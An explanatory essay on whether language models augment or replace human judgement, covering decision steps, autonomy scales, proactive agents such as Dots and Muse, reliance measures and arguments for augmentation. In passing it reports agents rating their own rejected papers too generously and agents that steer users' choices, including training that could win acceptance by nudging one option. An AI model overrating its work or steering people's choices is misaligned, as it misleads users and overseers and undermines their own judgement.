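# Language models as partners in human decisions: augmenting or replacing human judgement

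## Judgement, decisions and the roles a language model can take

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to respond to text with text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. At first, people used them mostly to answer questions and draft text. Models now also point out problems that nobody asked about, set out options and recommend one. Some then act on the choice as agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task over several steps, for instance by searching the web, editing files or sending messages.

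People now use language models in decisions they regard as their own, such as which treatment to accept or whom to hire. Some people want models to strengthen human judgement and leave the choice with the person. Others would let a model decide wherever it judges better than people do. Still others hold that some decisions belong to people however well models judge. Judgement here means forming a view and choosing when the available facts and rules do not determine the answer. Deciding whether to take a job in another city requires much more of it than filling in a tax form from complete records.

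As of December 2026, the strongest models match or exceed experts on many clearly specified tasks with checkable results. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, list graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, software engineering tests and structured diagnosis among the areas where models passed expert baselines between 2023 and 2026. Agents also carry out much of the workflow of empirical research, from literature search to running experiments and writing reports, according to *rTaste* (2026), a paper on the research judgement of agents. However, the same paper cites a risk assessment by the evaluator METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI developers relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. In the case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents settled on a research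 direction well before the evidence warranted it, and they mostly gave a "weak reject" to their own papers that human experts rejected outright.

### The steps of a decision

A decision, such as whether to accept a job in another city, involves roughly six steps: noticing that there is a decision to make, framing it, finding options, weighing them, choosing, and checking the result. A language model can contribute to every step. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, reviewed 113 papers on the use of models in decision-making, most often in medicine, and identified 17 recurring roles for the model. Many of those roles fit one step better than the others.

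Someone who receives a job offer knows they must decide whether to accept it, but they can easily overlook the smaller decisions involved. For example, the lease on their present flat may renew automatically a week before the new employer wants an answer. A proactive model, one that offers information, advice or action without a request at that moment, could point this out if it had access to the person's email and calendar.

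Framing determines what a decision is about. "Should I take this job?" and "Where do I want to live for the next ten years?" lead to different options and standards of success. In the role that Chappidi and colleagues call the formalizer, a model turns a problem described in ordinary words into variables and constraints. For the job decision, the constraints might be a minimum income after rent and a maximum travel time to an ageing parent. The wording of the request can also affect the advice. Chappidi and colleagues cite a finding that models are biased towards answering "no" in moral dilemmas, which suggests that "should I go?" and "should I stay?" could produce contradictory advice.

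The person may see only two options, going and staying. A model could suggest others, such as a later start date, partly remote work, a six-month trial before the family moves, or a conversation with the current employer about pay. Some of these will be useless, and the person may know immediately which ones.

Models can help people weigh options in several ways. They can collect and arrange facts about rents, taxes and schools. They can also help structure a person's own thinking. One system in the review walked participants through their goals, pointed out conflicts between those goals and posed a question for reflection. A model can also argue against the option the person favours, or raise relevant considerations under an instruction to give no verdict.

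Fluent reasons are weak evidence at this step, however. When Chappidi and colleagues asked an OpenAI model to explain opposite conclusions about the same radiology report, it cited the same small defect in a lung artery as a sign of a blood clot in one explanation and as possibly too little for a definite diagnosis in the other. Someone deciding whether to move therefore learns little from a good argument for moving until they have also read the best argument for staying.

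When a person is choosing, a model may recommend an option or give a verdict. Users often prompt a verdict without meaning to. Telling a model to answer as an experienced professional is among the most common techniques in the reviewed papers, and it mostly produces a final decision when the user might have wanted material for making one. A model can also check a decision before and after the person commits to it. For example, it can compare a job contract with what the employer promised by email, and six months later compare the actual budget with the forecast.

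Margondai and colleagues point out that the word "judgement" commonly covers two distinct abilities. One is setting preferences, which means specifying goals and what counts as success. The other is verification, the skill of evaluating output. In the job example, the person needs preferences to frame the decision and weigh the options, and verification to catch a mistake in the model's comparison of taxes, which they could miss even if they are clear about what they want.

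### Checkable questions and judgement calls

Some questions in the job decision have answers that anyone could verify, such as the take-home pay in the new city or whether the contract forbids work for a competitor. A forecast, such as whether the employer will still exist in two years, can be checked later. Whether higher pay outweighs weekly dinners with a parent is a judgement call, a decision on which more than one answer is defensible and none can be verified as correct. This remains true after the decision, because a person who moves never finds out what staying would have brought, and the move may change what they care about.

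Technical work also involves judgement calls. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, describe many of them as underdetermined, meaning that the evidence supports several defensible answers and the choice depends on the prior beliefs and assumptions of whoever makes it. In their experiment, they asked professional analysts to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out the five decisions involved. The analysts had to decide whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two standard methods to use to compare farms, whether to assess the whole membership or only the enrolled farms, and whether to count every farm equally or in proportion to its production. They then had to recommend that the cooperative extend the programme or end it. Turner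 observes that such choices can change the recommendation even when all the code and calculations are correct.

Accuracy is a meaningful score only for questions whose answers can be checked. Chappidi and colleagues could count a model's right and wrong answers on 100 radiology reports because each report was labelled with whether the patient had a clot in the lung. Nobody can attach such a label to the choice between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost. A claim that models judge better than people therefore has direct support only where the correct answers are known. Extending it to judgement calls requires a further argument, for example that skill at the checkable parts of a problem carries over to the rest.

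### From informing to deciding alone

Augmentation means that a person decides with a model's help, while replacement, or substitution, means that the model decides and no person weighs the individual case. These are the ends of a range, and four positions along it are enough for most purposes.

| What the model does | In the job example | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Compares pay, rents and schools in the two cities | Weighs the options and chooses |
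| Recommends | Advises acceptance and gives reasons | Takes or rejects the advice |
| Decides subject to review | Drafts an acceptance and sends it on Friday unless the person objects | Can stop or change the reply |
| Decides alone | Answers job offers under standing instructions | Learns the outcome |

A language model that makes decisions subject to human review can either augment or replace human judgement. A person who reads the model's draft, compares it with what they want and approves it has decided with the model's help. If the draft goes out because the review deadline passed and nobody opened it, the model has replaced the person for that decision.

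Engineers have used graded scales of this kind for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work, and a collaborator shares planning and execution with the agent. A consultant gives expertise and preferences when the agent asks. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs approval, and an observer can only monitor it.

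The label "consultant" has opposite implications on two of these scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, includes one by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is the consultant and takes on a substantive role only when a person calls on it. The person therefore leads on that scale, whereas the agent leads on the scale where the person is the consultant.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, and can let a weak one run unattended on a simple, narrow task. On this view, developers and the organisations that deploy the models choose whether people keep a role in decisions, and better models do not by themselves remove that role. An agent with low autonomy should leave to its user any action that involves subjective judgement, such as deciding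 which data sources are more reliable. It therefore has to recognise when such a choice comes up, and Feng and colleagues list how to do this reliably as an open question.

The level can also vary from step to step. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, with separate stages for acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In the job example, a model might do nearly all of the flat-hunting and none of the choosing between cities. They also stressed that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. Someone whose model screens 300 flats reviews a shortlist and never sees the flats the model dropped.

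### Who made the decision

The shortlist is one reason why a person's involvement does not settle who decided. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. This assumption can fail when the person approves without weighing anything, or weighs carefully but only among the options and facts that the model put forward. Chappidi and colleagues note that even cleaning and structuring data, which looks clerical, involves value-laden choices that can alter later results.

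Formal rules do not always capture this difference. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation concerns fully automated decisions, so adding a nominal human step may change how the law classifies a decision without changing how it is made. Requiring people to supervise algorithms does not guarantee that they can do it, either. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Green of 41 government policies with such requirements. Green concluded that people largely cannot perform the oversight these policies require.

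A better test is whether the outcome would have changed if the model had favoured staying and produced equally good arguments for it. If the person would then have stayed, the model's lean (the option it tends to favour) settled the matter, whoever signed the letter. If the person would have left anyway, the decision was theirs, even if they used the model at every step. The test has limits, because advice that never changed an outcome would be useless, and people sometimes change their minds because they learned something true and important from the model. It is most informative when both options are defensible and the model adds arguments but no new facts.

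### Gain, synergy, overreliance and deference

When a question's answer can be checked, researchers can measure how well a person and a model do together. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, the person alone gets 60 right, the model alone gets 80, and the person who can see the model's answers gets 74.

- Gain over the person alone: 74 − 60 = 14
- Synergy, measured against the better of the two alone: 74 − 80 = −6

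A model can improve a person's score considerably without producing synergy (also called complementarity) if the model would have scored higher alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call the person's gain "human augmentation". They consider it a useful measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. In other cases, they argue, most people implicitly expect synergy, since otherwise one could simply use the person or the model alone, whichever is better.

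The joint score of 74 could arise as follows. The model gives 80 right answers, but the person overrules 10 of them and gets those questions wrong. The model gives 20 wrong answers, of which the person corrects 4 and accepts 16. The joint score is the model's own score, minus the right answers the person overrules, plus the wrong answers the person corrects: 80 − 10 + 4 = 74. Synergy here requires the person to correct more errors than they introduce.

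Accepting the 16 wrong answers is overreliance, and rejecting the 10 right ones is underreliance. Eliminating overreliance does not necessarily raise the score. A person who accepted every answer would overrely on all 20 errors and still score 80, six points more than the person who tried to tell good answers from bad.

Experiments use different tasks and scales, so reviewers convert their results to a common unit. One such unit, Hedges' g, is the difference between two groups' average results in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual results scatter, with a slight adjustment for small samples. If the standard deviation is 20 points, a gain of 10 points is a g of 0.5, which by convention counts as medium. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report a similar average gain of 0.53 across 420 papers, but no synergy on average.

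None of these scores can be calculated for a judgement call. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that the concept assumes there is a truth to check against. Adopting a model's view on a question that has no right answer is deference. Researchers can still measure it by varying which option the model favours and observing whether people's choices follow. In the farming experiment, a coin flip decided which option each analyst's agent would favour, so an analyst who ignored the agent would have chosen the same option about half the time. On the four choices of method, the analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time. That figure measures the agent's influence, but it does not show that the analysts chose badly, since both options were defensible on every call.

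## From answering questions to taking the initiative

The analysts in the farming experiment gave their agents a task and received advice along the way. A growing number of products start work without being given a task. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects AI that runs constantly in the background to be the next phase after chat models and agents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees "proactive AI" as the next big phase*. *Towards AI as Colleagues* (Quan, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change, with models moving beyond single tasks and contributing perspectives as participants in a team.

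The claim that language models have gone from supportive tools to partners that shape people's choices needs more than one kind of evidence. Product descriptions can show that models now act without being asked, but showing that people choose differently as a result takes an experiment, or at least a close record of use. Whether a model counts as a partner also depends partly on what one expects of a partner.

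### What Dots and Muse do unasked

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that keep working when the user is not chatting with them. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives everyday examples. A Dot may notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or watch several websites for flats within the user's budget. If a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, the Dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Dots can also send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended Dots from a $100 monthly plan to a $20 one on 2 December.

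Meta's Muse, a rival agent launched in September 2026, also keeps working after the user closes the app. In *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, Constantin (2026) reports that Muse makes unprompted suggestions and can turn a saved recipe video into a shopping list. In one of Meta's promotional messages, Muse mentions that Halloween is coming and offers to order costumes. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That shows wide interest, but it is little evidence of how often people follow Muse's suggestions.

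Proactive language models contribute most at the first step of a decision, noticing that there is one to make. They influence which matters people make decisions about, whereas a model that only answers questions leaves the noticing to them. A user who trusts a proactive model to watch for something may stop looking, so what the model doesn't flag can matter too.

### When software should act unasked

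A proactive model has to monitor the person's context, infer a goal, decide whether to speak, and act. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes an OpenAI demonstration that includes all of these steps. A Dot detects that its user is working through dinner and checks the calendar. It infers that the user may want food and offers two delivery options with prices. After the user picks one, it prepares the order and waits for approval before placing it.

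Deciding whether to speak is the hardest part of taking the initiative. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out the standard analysis of this decision in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that read incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and could open the calendar without being asked.

Suppose that help brings a benefit B if the person wants it and a cost C if they do not, and that staying silent counts as zero. If p is the probability that the person wants help, acting is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average. Software should therefore act when

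p > C / (B + C)

With B = 3 and C = 1, the threshold is 0.25. At p = 0.4, the expected value of acting is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the software should act. At p = 0.2, it is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the software should stay silent. The threshold rises with the harm a mistake would do. If the action is sending an email that the user cannot recall, and C is 6, the threshold is about 0.67.

Horvitz also let the software ask first. Suppose that asking has a benefit of 2 if the person wants help, allowing for the effort of answering, and a loss of 0.2 if they do not. Asking is then better than silence once p, the probability that the person wants help, exceeds 0.2/2.2, or about 0.09. Acting straight away is better than asking only when p exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. When a question causes little disturbance, the software therefore speaks more often and acts alone less often. The dinner demonstration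 follows this pattern, with one question about the meal and another before payment.

C in this rule measures how bad an unwanted interruption is, but leaves out any effect on what the person then chooses. The user in the demonstration might have cooked, gone home or skipped the meal, but the offer narrowed the choice to two deliveries. If the user orders, the rule counts a benefit, even though they may have wanted delivery only because the Dot suggested it. The rule treats p as a fact about the person that the software has to estimate, but the offer itself may change p.

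A designer could add a term D for the harm of steering the person, which applies whether or not they welcome the help. The threshold becomes (C + D)/(B + C), and with D = 1 it doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. D is hard to estimate, because a judgement call has no correct answer against which to measure the harm.

### Training models to take the initiative

Developers can get some initiative from a model by instructing it to offer help. Changing how the model is trained achieves more, because ordinary training favours replies that look good on their own. A model trained this way tends to answer a vague request at once, even when asking the user a question first would lead to a better result.

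*CollabLLM* (2025), by Wu, Galley and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft, trains a model by rewarding replies that lead to better conversations. For each possible reply, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for several turns. The reply's score depends on whether these simulated conversations complete the task, how much text the user has to read and write, and how interactive another model judges them to be. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. A question that looks unhelpful by itself can score well because it prevents several rounds of correction later. In a test with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

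CollabLLM takes the initiative within a conversation the user has begun, whereas *Proactive Agent* (2024), by Lu, Yang and colleagues, trains a model to start one. They collected records of people's computer activity and had a model predict what help would be useful at each moment. Human annotators marked whether they would accept or reject each prediction, and a reward model learned to imitate their judgements. The team then used a dataset of 6,790 events to train models that offer help unasked. Their best model reached an F1 score of about 66%. This score falls when a model offers unwanted help or fails to offer help that would be welcome, so mistakes remained common.

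*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent for completing the task, asking essential questions without burdening the user, and adapting to the preferences of different simulated users. This training accounts for how much an interruption bothers each user, as Horvitz's rule requires.

All three methods are sensible ways to make help more welcome, but like the rule, they don't measure what people would have done without the help. When an annotator accepts an offer, that shows only that people want such offers. This matters little on a task with a checkable result, because success in the task is a separate measure. For judgement calls, acceptance may be the only signal, and a model could gain acceptance by making one option easy to accept.

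### A week with proactive writing partners

Writing is a good place to observe models taking the initiative, since writers constantly choose what to argue and what to leave out. For *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), Zhang, Davis and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Cornell University gave 16 people a text editor with proactive AI partners for one week. Each writer could create partners by describing a role, such as finding evidence or challenging an argument, and when the partner should step in.

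The editor checked for a chance to help whenever the writer paused for five seconds, finished a sentence or selected some text. It then sent a language model the draft, the writer's stated goal and the last 15 seconds of keystrokes. The model chose one or two partners whose conditions fitted the situation, or none. A small tag appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds. A writer who clicked on it saw a sentence describing what they seemed to be doing, followed by a suggestion in the form of a question. They could ignore the suggestion, think about it, discuss it, or let the partner change the text.

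| What prompted the tag | Tags shown | Ignored | Opened, no text requested | Partner asked to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| End of sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selected text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |
| All | 1,100 | 58% | 20% | 22% |

Writers ignored most of the offers, often because they already knew what to write next. Pauses were the least reliable cue, since a person who stops typing may be stuck or concentrating. If we take opening a tag as a sign that the writer wanted help, p was about 0.42 overall and 0.36 after a pause, both above the threshold of 0.25 in the worked example. A tag that disappears by itself also disrupts writing less than a window that covers the page, which helps explain why the writers rated the support 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness despite ignoring more than half of it.

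The interviews contain better evidence on whether the partners shaped choices. One writer noticed through a partner that an argument was one-sided. Another had never connected databases with memory leaks until a partner suggested it, and said that it then became "a kind of my idea". When writers asked a partner to write, they kept the result 84% of the time. Some were wary of this option. One thought that people might click it every time, which would limit their creativity.

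These accounts suggest that the partners may influence writers in both welcome and less welcome ways. The writer with the one-sided argument gained a view they could weigh, while the writer with the memory leak took in an idea and soon regarded it as their own. The study had no comparison group that wrote without partners, so it cannot show how much the suggestions changed what people argued. All the participants worked at a large software company and already used AI for writing at least weekly, and they had designed many of the partners themselves. People may respond differently to an agent that comes with a company's default settings.

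### Who decides what in recorded use

Two larger bodies of evidence describe how people and models divide the work. The first is the review by Chappidi and colleagues, who screened 263 papers and identified the 17 roles by coding the 113 that kept a human in the decision. The roles range from explaining a prediction to arguing for a minority view in a group. They counted 19 papers in which a model explained its own prediction and only two in which it helped people reason without giving a verdict. One of those two found that the extra effort led many people to discard the advice altogether.

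The review shows that models do more than supply facts, but it is weak evidence of a shift towards initiative. It covers papers from 2023 to 2025 and excludes autonomous systems designed to bypass human review. None of its 17 definitions depends on who starts the exchange. The role closest to initiative is a version of the "second opinion" in which the model sorts cases and decides which need a person's attention. The designers gave the model that power, but the people who receive the cases no longer choose which to examine.

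The second comes from software development, where agents are most established in everyday work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions that some 235,000 people had with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions.

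To calculate these shares, Anthropic had a language model list every meaningful decision in each session. The model classified each decision as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) or execution (such as which files to change and which commands to run), and attributed it to Claude or the user. This gave two percentages per session, and the published figures are averages of these.

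The method weights all decisions equally. In a hypothetical session with 10 planning and 40 execution decisions, a person making the average share of each would make 7 planning decisions and 8 execution decisions. That is 15 of the 50 decisions, but the 7 planning decisions might matter more than the other 43 combined. Small technical choices can also have large consequences, as the choice of comparison method did in the farming case.

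Attributing decisions is even harder. If Claude proposes three approaches and the user picks the second, both have contributed, but the method has to credit one of them. A user can also make a planning decision by approving what the agent prefers, as the analysts did when they followed their agents on most choices of method. The 70% is therefore better read as the share of planning decisions recorded as the user's own. The model's true influence on planning could be considerably larger than the remaining 30%.

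Other details also suggest that the person directs the work and the agent carries it out. Each prompt led to about ten actions by Claude. The number fell to about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions themselves, and rose to about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. People with more expertise in the task delegated more work per prompt. A prompt led to 12 actions in typical expert sessions and five in novice sessions, so heavy delegation does not by itself mean that the person has lost control.

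However, Claude Code users start each session with a request, and Anthropic left out the substantial amount of use in which the agent runs without interactive prompts. A single average over seven months also cannot show a trend from tool to partner. The study describes a stable division of labour between people who know roughly what they want and an agent that works out how to do it. Dots and Muse operate where people may not yet know what they want, so figures from coding may not apply to them.

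### Thought partners, System 0 and the question of a stake

Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, in *Building machines that learn and think with people* (2024), set out what a model would need to be a "thought partner". It should understand the person, including their goals, beliefs and limitations, and the person should understand it well enough to predict its behaviour. Both should have a sound enough understanding of the world they are reasoning about. Collins and colleagues doubt that training ever larger models will be enough, and propose building in explicit models of how people think. They describe a goal for designers more than existing products.

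The writing partners of Zhang and colleagues met the first condition only in part. They had a draft, a goal and 15 seconds of keystrokes, which was often too little to tell whether a writer needed help or was thinking. Each partner's opening sentence, about what the writer seemed to be doing, helped meet the second condition because writers used it to check whether the partner had understood them. Personal agents with access to email and calendars have far more context, though they can know someone's appointments without knowing what that person cares about.

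Even so, people can experience models as colleagues. Quan and colleagues had 20 people develop ideas both with a single assistant and with a group of AI characters that talked to one another and to the user. The participants felt more social presence with the group and rated their results as better and more novel. Because they rated their own results, the study doesn't show whether the ideas actually improved.

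Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues place the model elsewhere in *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* (2024). Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking, called System 1, from slow, analytical thinking, called System 2. On this account AI forms a "System 0" outside the person, which selects and processes information before either of the others begins. It has no understanding of its own and depends on people to give its output meaning. (Tri-System Theory, which also adds AI to the two systems, comes with experiments on how people adopt its answers.)

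System 0 describes proactive models better than the image of two partners at a table does. A person can see and answer a partner's argument, but when a model gives them a shortlist of flats, they cannot see how it chose them, however well they then reason about the list. System 0 is a conceptual proposal and does not establish how much this kind of selection affects decisions. Search engines and newspaper editors also filter what people see, but a personal agent filters for one individual, with access to their messages, and can act on the result.

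A more basic objection is that a system with no stake in the outcome is not a partner. A friend who advises someone against moving to another city may keep or lose a neighbour, and will have to face that person if the advice turns out badly, while a model has nothing comparable at stake. Evans, Robbins and Bryson, in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), add that collaboration requires parties of roughly similar standing who can each act on intentions and take responsibility. They argue that a machine may have wide freedom in how it pursues its goals, but a human always sets those goals, and that person's interests may differ from the user's.

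One reply is that people accept advice from professionals who are barely affected by the result, such as lawyers, who do not go to prison with their clients. But a lawyer can lose a licence or a reputation, which gives the client some protection that a model with no stake cannot offer. The reply works better if "partner" means only that the model contributes ideas and responds to the person's aims, as many of the writing partners did.

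A model's advice can shape a choice even if the model doesn't care about the outcome, so the objection doesn't rule out its influence. But the developer has a stake even if the model has none, so users should look to the developer's interests. A proactive product gives the developer's design choices more opportunities to affect users. When Meta launched Muse, it promised to keep conversations away from its advertising systems. Constantin pointed out that this was a policy and that nothing in the system yet enforced it.

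## The case for augmentation

The idea that computers should strengthen human judgement and leave the choice to the person is decades older than language models. It now has supporters in medicine, economics and the study of decision-making. "We want to empower humans," says Cleotilde Gonzalez, a decision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, in *The Next Generation of AI Won’t Replace Humans* (Bittel, 2026). *The augmented physician* (Bouabida, Chaves and Anane, 2026) argues for augmentation in medicine, where thousands of new papers appear every day, too many for any doctor to keep up with. It proposes that AI filter and organise this material while doctors exercise judgement and take responsibility for the final decision.

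Gonzalez accepts that machines may fully take over routine, well-defined decisions. The case for augmentation concerns decisions that need ethical reasoning or an understanding of context.

### Licklider's partnership and Engelbart's clerk

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a close partnership in which people would set goals, form hypotheses, choose criteria and evaluate results, while computers did the routine work in between. He based this partly on a record of his own working hours, which showed that about 85% of his "thinking" time went to getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments to a comparable form, then needed only seconds to see what he wanted to know. He also admitted that he chose what to attempt largely by how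 much clerical work it would take. Licklider acknowledged that his record of one person's work was thin evidence, but it suggests that a machine that does the clerical work can change which questions people take on.

Licklider contrasted this partnership with "semi-automatic" systems, whose designers had tried to automate everything and left people to do whatever the machines could not. He also expected the partnership to end, because machines would probably outdo the human brain at most things eventually. He guessed that it might last 10 years or 500.

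In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined his goal as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He imagined an architect designing a house on a steep hillside with a computer "clerk". The architect enters walls and floors, looks at the building from the road, and follows the future occupants through their day to see where doors get in the way. The clerk calculates that one window will reflect strong sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

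Engelbart held that people extend their abilities through artefacts, language, methods and training, and he wanted to improve the trained person and all of these together. A hospital that buys a language model but keeps its old procedures and training has changed only the artefact.

The architect in Engelbart's example came to the screen with several layouts already in mind. A language model can now suggest layouts, and it can also form hypotheses, a task Licklider reserved for people. The case for augmentation therefore needs reasons for a person to keep making the decisions even when the machine can do more than clerical work.

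### Minds that extend into tools

Engelbart treated a person and their tools as one system. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) went further, arguing that a tool can be part of a person's mind. In their best-known example, Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has dementia, looks up the address in the notebook where he writes down what he learns. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers count it as part of his mind.

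On this view, minds have long extended into tools, and thinking with a model can still be a person's own thinking. The tool need not work like a brain. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Wilson and Clark's later point that the inner and outer parts of such a system are usually very different in nature and complement each other.

Language models fit this account less well than notebooks do. Clark and Chalmers required a tool to be reliably available, easy to access and automatically trusted. Margondai and colleagues point out that nobody should trust a model's output automatically, so a person who uses a model well consults it rather than making it part of their mind. Otto also wrote his notebook himself, whereas a model can supply reasons and preferences that its user never had.

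The extended-mind argument answers the worry that any outside help makes a judgement less one's own, but it gives no reason to think that the resulting judgement is good, or better than the model's. Four other arguments address the choice between augmentation and replacement more directly.

### What people know and models do not

1. People know things about a case that the model does not.
2. Some of these things affect which decision is best.
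3. Therefore a person who combines the model's output with their own knowledge can decide better than the model alone.

People making decisions may know things that are rarely recorded in a database. A doctor may notice that a patient agrees to a treatment but looks frightened of it, and a manager may know that two people on a proposed team no longer speak to each other.

The strength of the case for augmentation depends on what information the model has. A personal agent with access to someone's email and calendar may detect a clash of dates that its user has forgotten. Models can also learn some of what professionals learn through experience. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant for aircraft mechanics, trained on a vast set of cases that experienced technicians had met in the field. As companies record more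 of their work, people will less often have relevant information that the model lacks.

The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. A manager who knows about the quarrel could tell the model and let it choose the team. The manager's private knowledge is needed, but that alone doesn't make them the best person to decide. A supporter of augmentation can reply that people often realise what is relevant only when they see a proposal. The manager may not think of the quarrel until the model puts both names on the list. This is a good reason to show people a draft decision before it takes effect, though it only helps if they read it.

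### Different mistakes

1. People and models make mistakes on different cases.
2. Where only one of them is wrong, the other can correct the mistake.
3. Therefore the two together can make fewer mistakes than either alone.

The second premise holds only if someone can tell whether the person or the model is wrong. In the earlier hypothetical test of 100 questions, the person alone gets 60 right and the model alone gets 80. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and the two make mistakes independently.

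| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 48 | 32 |
| Model wrong | 12 | 8 |

The person and the model disagree on 44 questions. If the person always sided with the right answer, they would score 48 + 44 = 92, and if they always sided with the model, they would score 80. To beat the model, the person therefore has to pick the right answer on more than 32 of the 44, or about 73%.

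This becomes harder as models improve. If the model gets 95 questions right and the person still gets 60, they disagree on 41, and the model is right on 38 of those. The person must choose correctly in more than 93% of these disagreements to improve on the model's score, and even perfect choices would raise it only from 95 to 98. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* questions why a person should take part at all if accuracy is the only concern.

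People also get little help in telling good answers from bad when they make a decision. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that complementarity can be measured only after a decision is made. The model's own confidence may not help much. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xiong and others in which models mostly stated confidence of 80–100%, whether or not they were right.

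One solution is to decide in advance which mistakes the model should catch. Aarti Singh, a colleague of Gonzalez, told Bittel that missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm, so a hospital might use AI to flag scans where the radiologist may have missed a cancer. The radiologist still judges each flagged scan, but no longer has to guess which readings need a second look. Bittel cites a 2022 study of nearly 1.2 million mammograms in which the share of cancers found was 2.6 percentage points higher for radiologists paired with AI than for a radiologist alone. That comparison doesn't show whether the pair also did better than the AI alone, which is the harder test of this argument.

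Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a tool that replaces people has to be nearly flawless, while a tool that assists them can be useful despite many faults, as a stethoscope is. But unlike a stethoscope, a language model often interprets the evidence for the doctor, and a faulty diagnosis in fluent prose can leave the doctor worse off than no diagnosis. Near-perfection is also too strict a standard for many decisions, since the person the model would replace makes mistakes too.

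### Goals that take shape along the way

1. To hand over a decision, a person has to say what would count as a good result.
2. In many decisions, people work this out only by looking at the options and what each would involve.
3. Therefore they cannot hand over those decisions beforehand without also handing over the choice of goal.

Licklider observed that many technical problems are very hard to think through in advance and easier to solve by guided trial and error. He quoted the mathematician Henri Poincaré's remark that the question is often "What is the question?" The architect in Engelbart's example likewise keeps lists of specifications and revises them as the building takes shape.

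In the job example, a person might tell a model to accept the offer that leaves the most money after rent. That offer is in another city. The person realises how much they value the weekly dinners with their parent only when they imagine living there. A model that had already accepted the offer would have followed its instructions without taking those dinners into account.

Greater accuracy does not solve this problem, because accuracy has to be measured against a goal and the person has not settled on one yet. This argument for augmentation is therefore the most durable of the four. A model could instead predict which goals the person would eventually choose. Gonzalez told Bittel that her group's models of human decision-making can match up to 95% of a person's choices in some controlled tasks after observing a few dozen decisions, but most people make far fewer decisions than that about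 moving to another city. Such a prediction would also include the person's mistakes, and the goals they choose may depend on which options they see first.

The argument applies only where goals are unsettled. Someone who wants the fastest route to the airport loses nothing by letting a model pick it. The argument also depends on the person taking part while the options are still open, since a person who approves a finished plan has less chance to discover what they want. And a model that helps someone clarify their goals can influence which goals they arrive at.

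### Bargaining power

Replacing people can have costs even when the decisions remain just as good. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues as follows:

1. Workers whom a business cannot do without can bargain for pay and for a say in decisions.
2. Machines that copy what workers do make those workers easier to do without.
3. Income and power then move to whoever controls the machines, and the people who lose out lack the power to reverse this.
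4. Therefore society should favour technology that augments workers.

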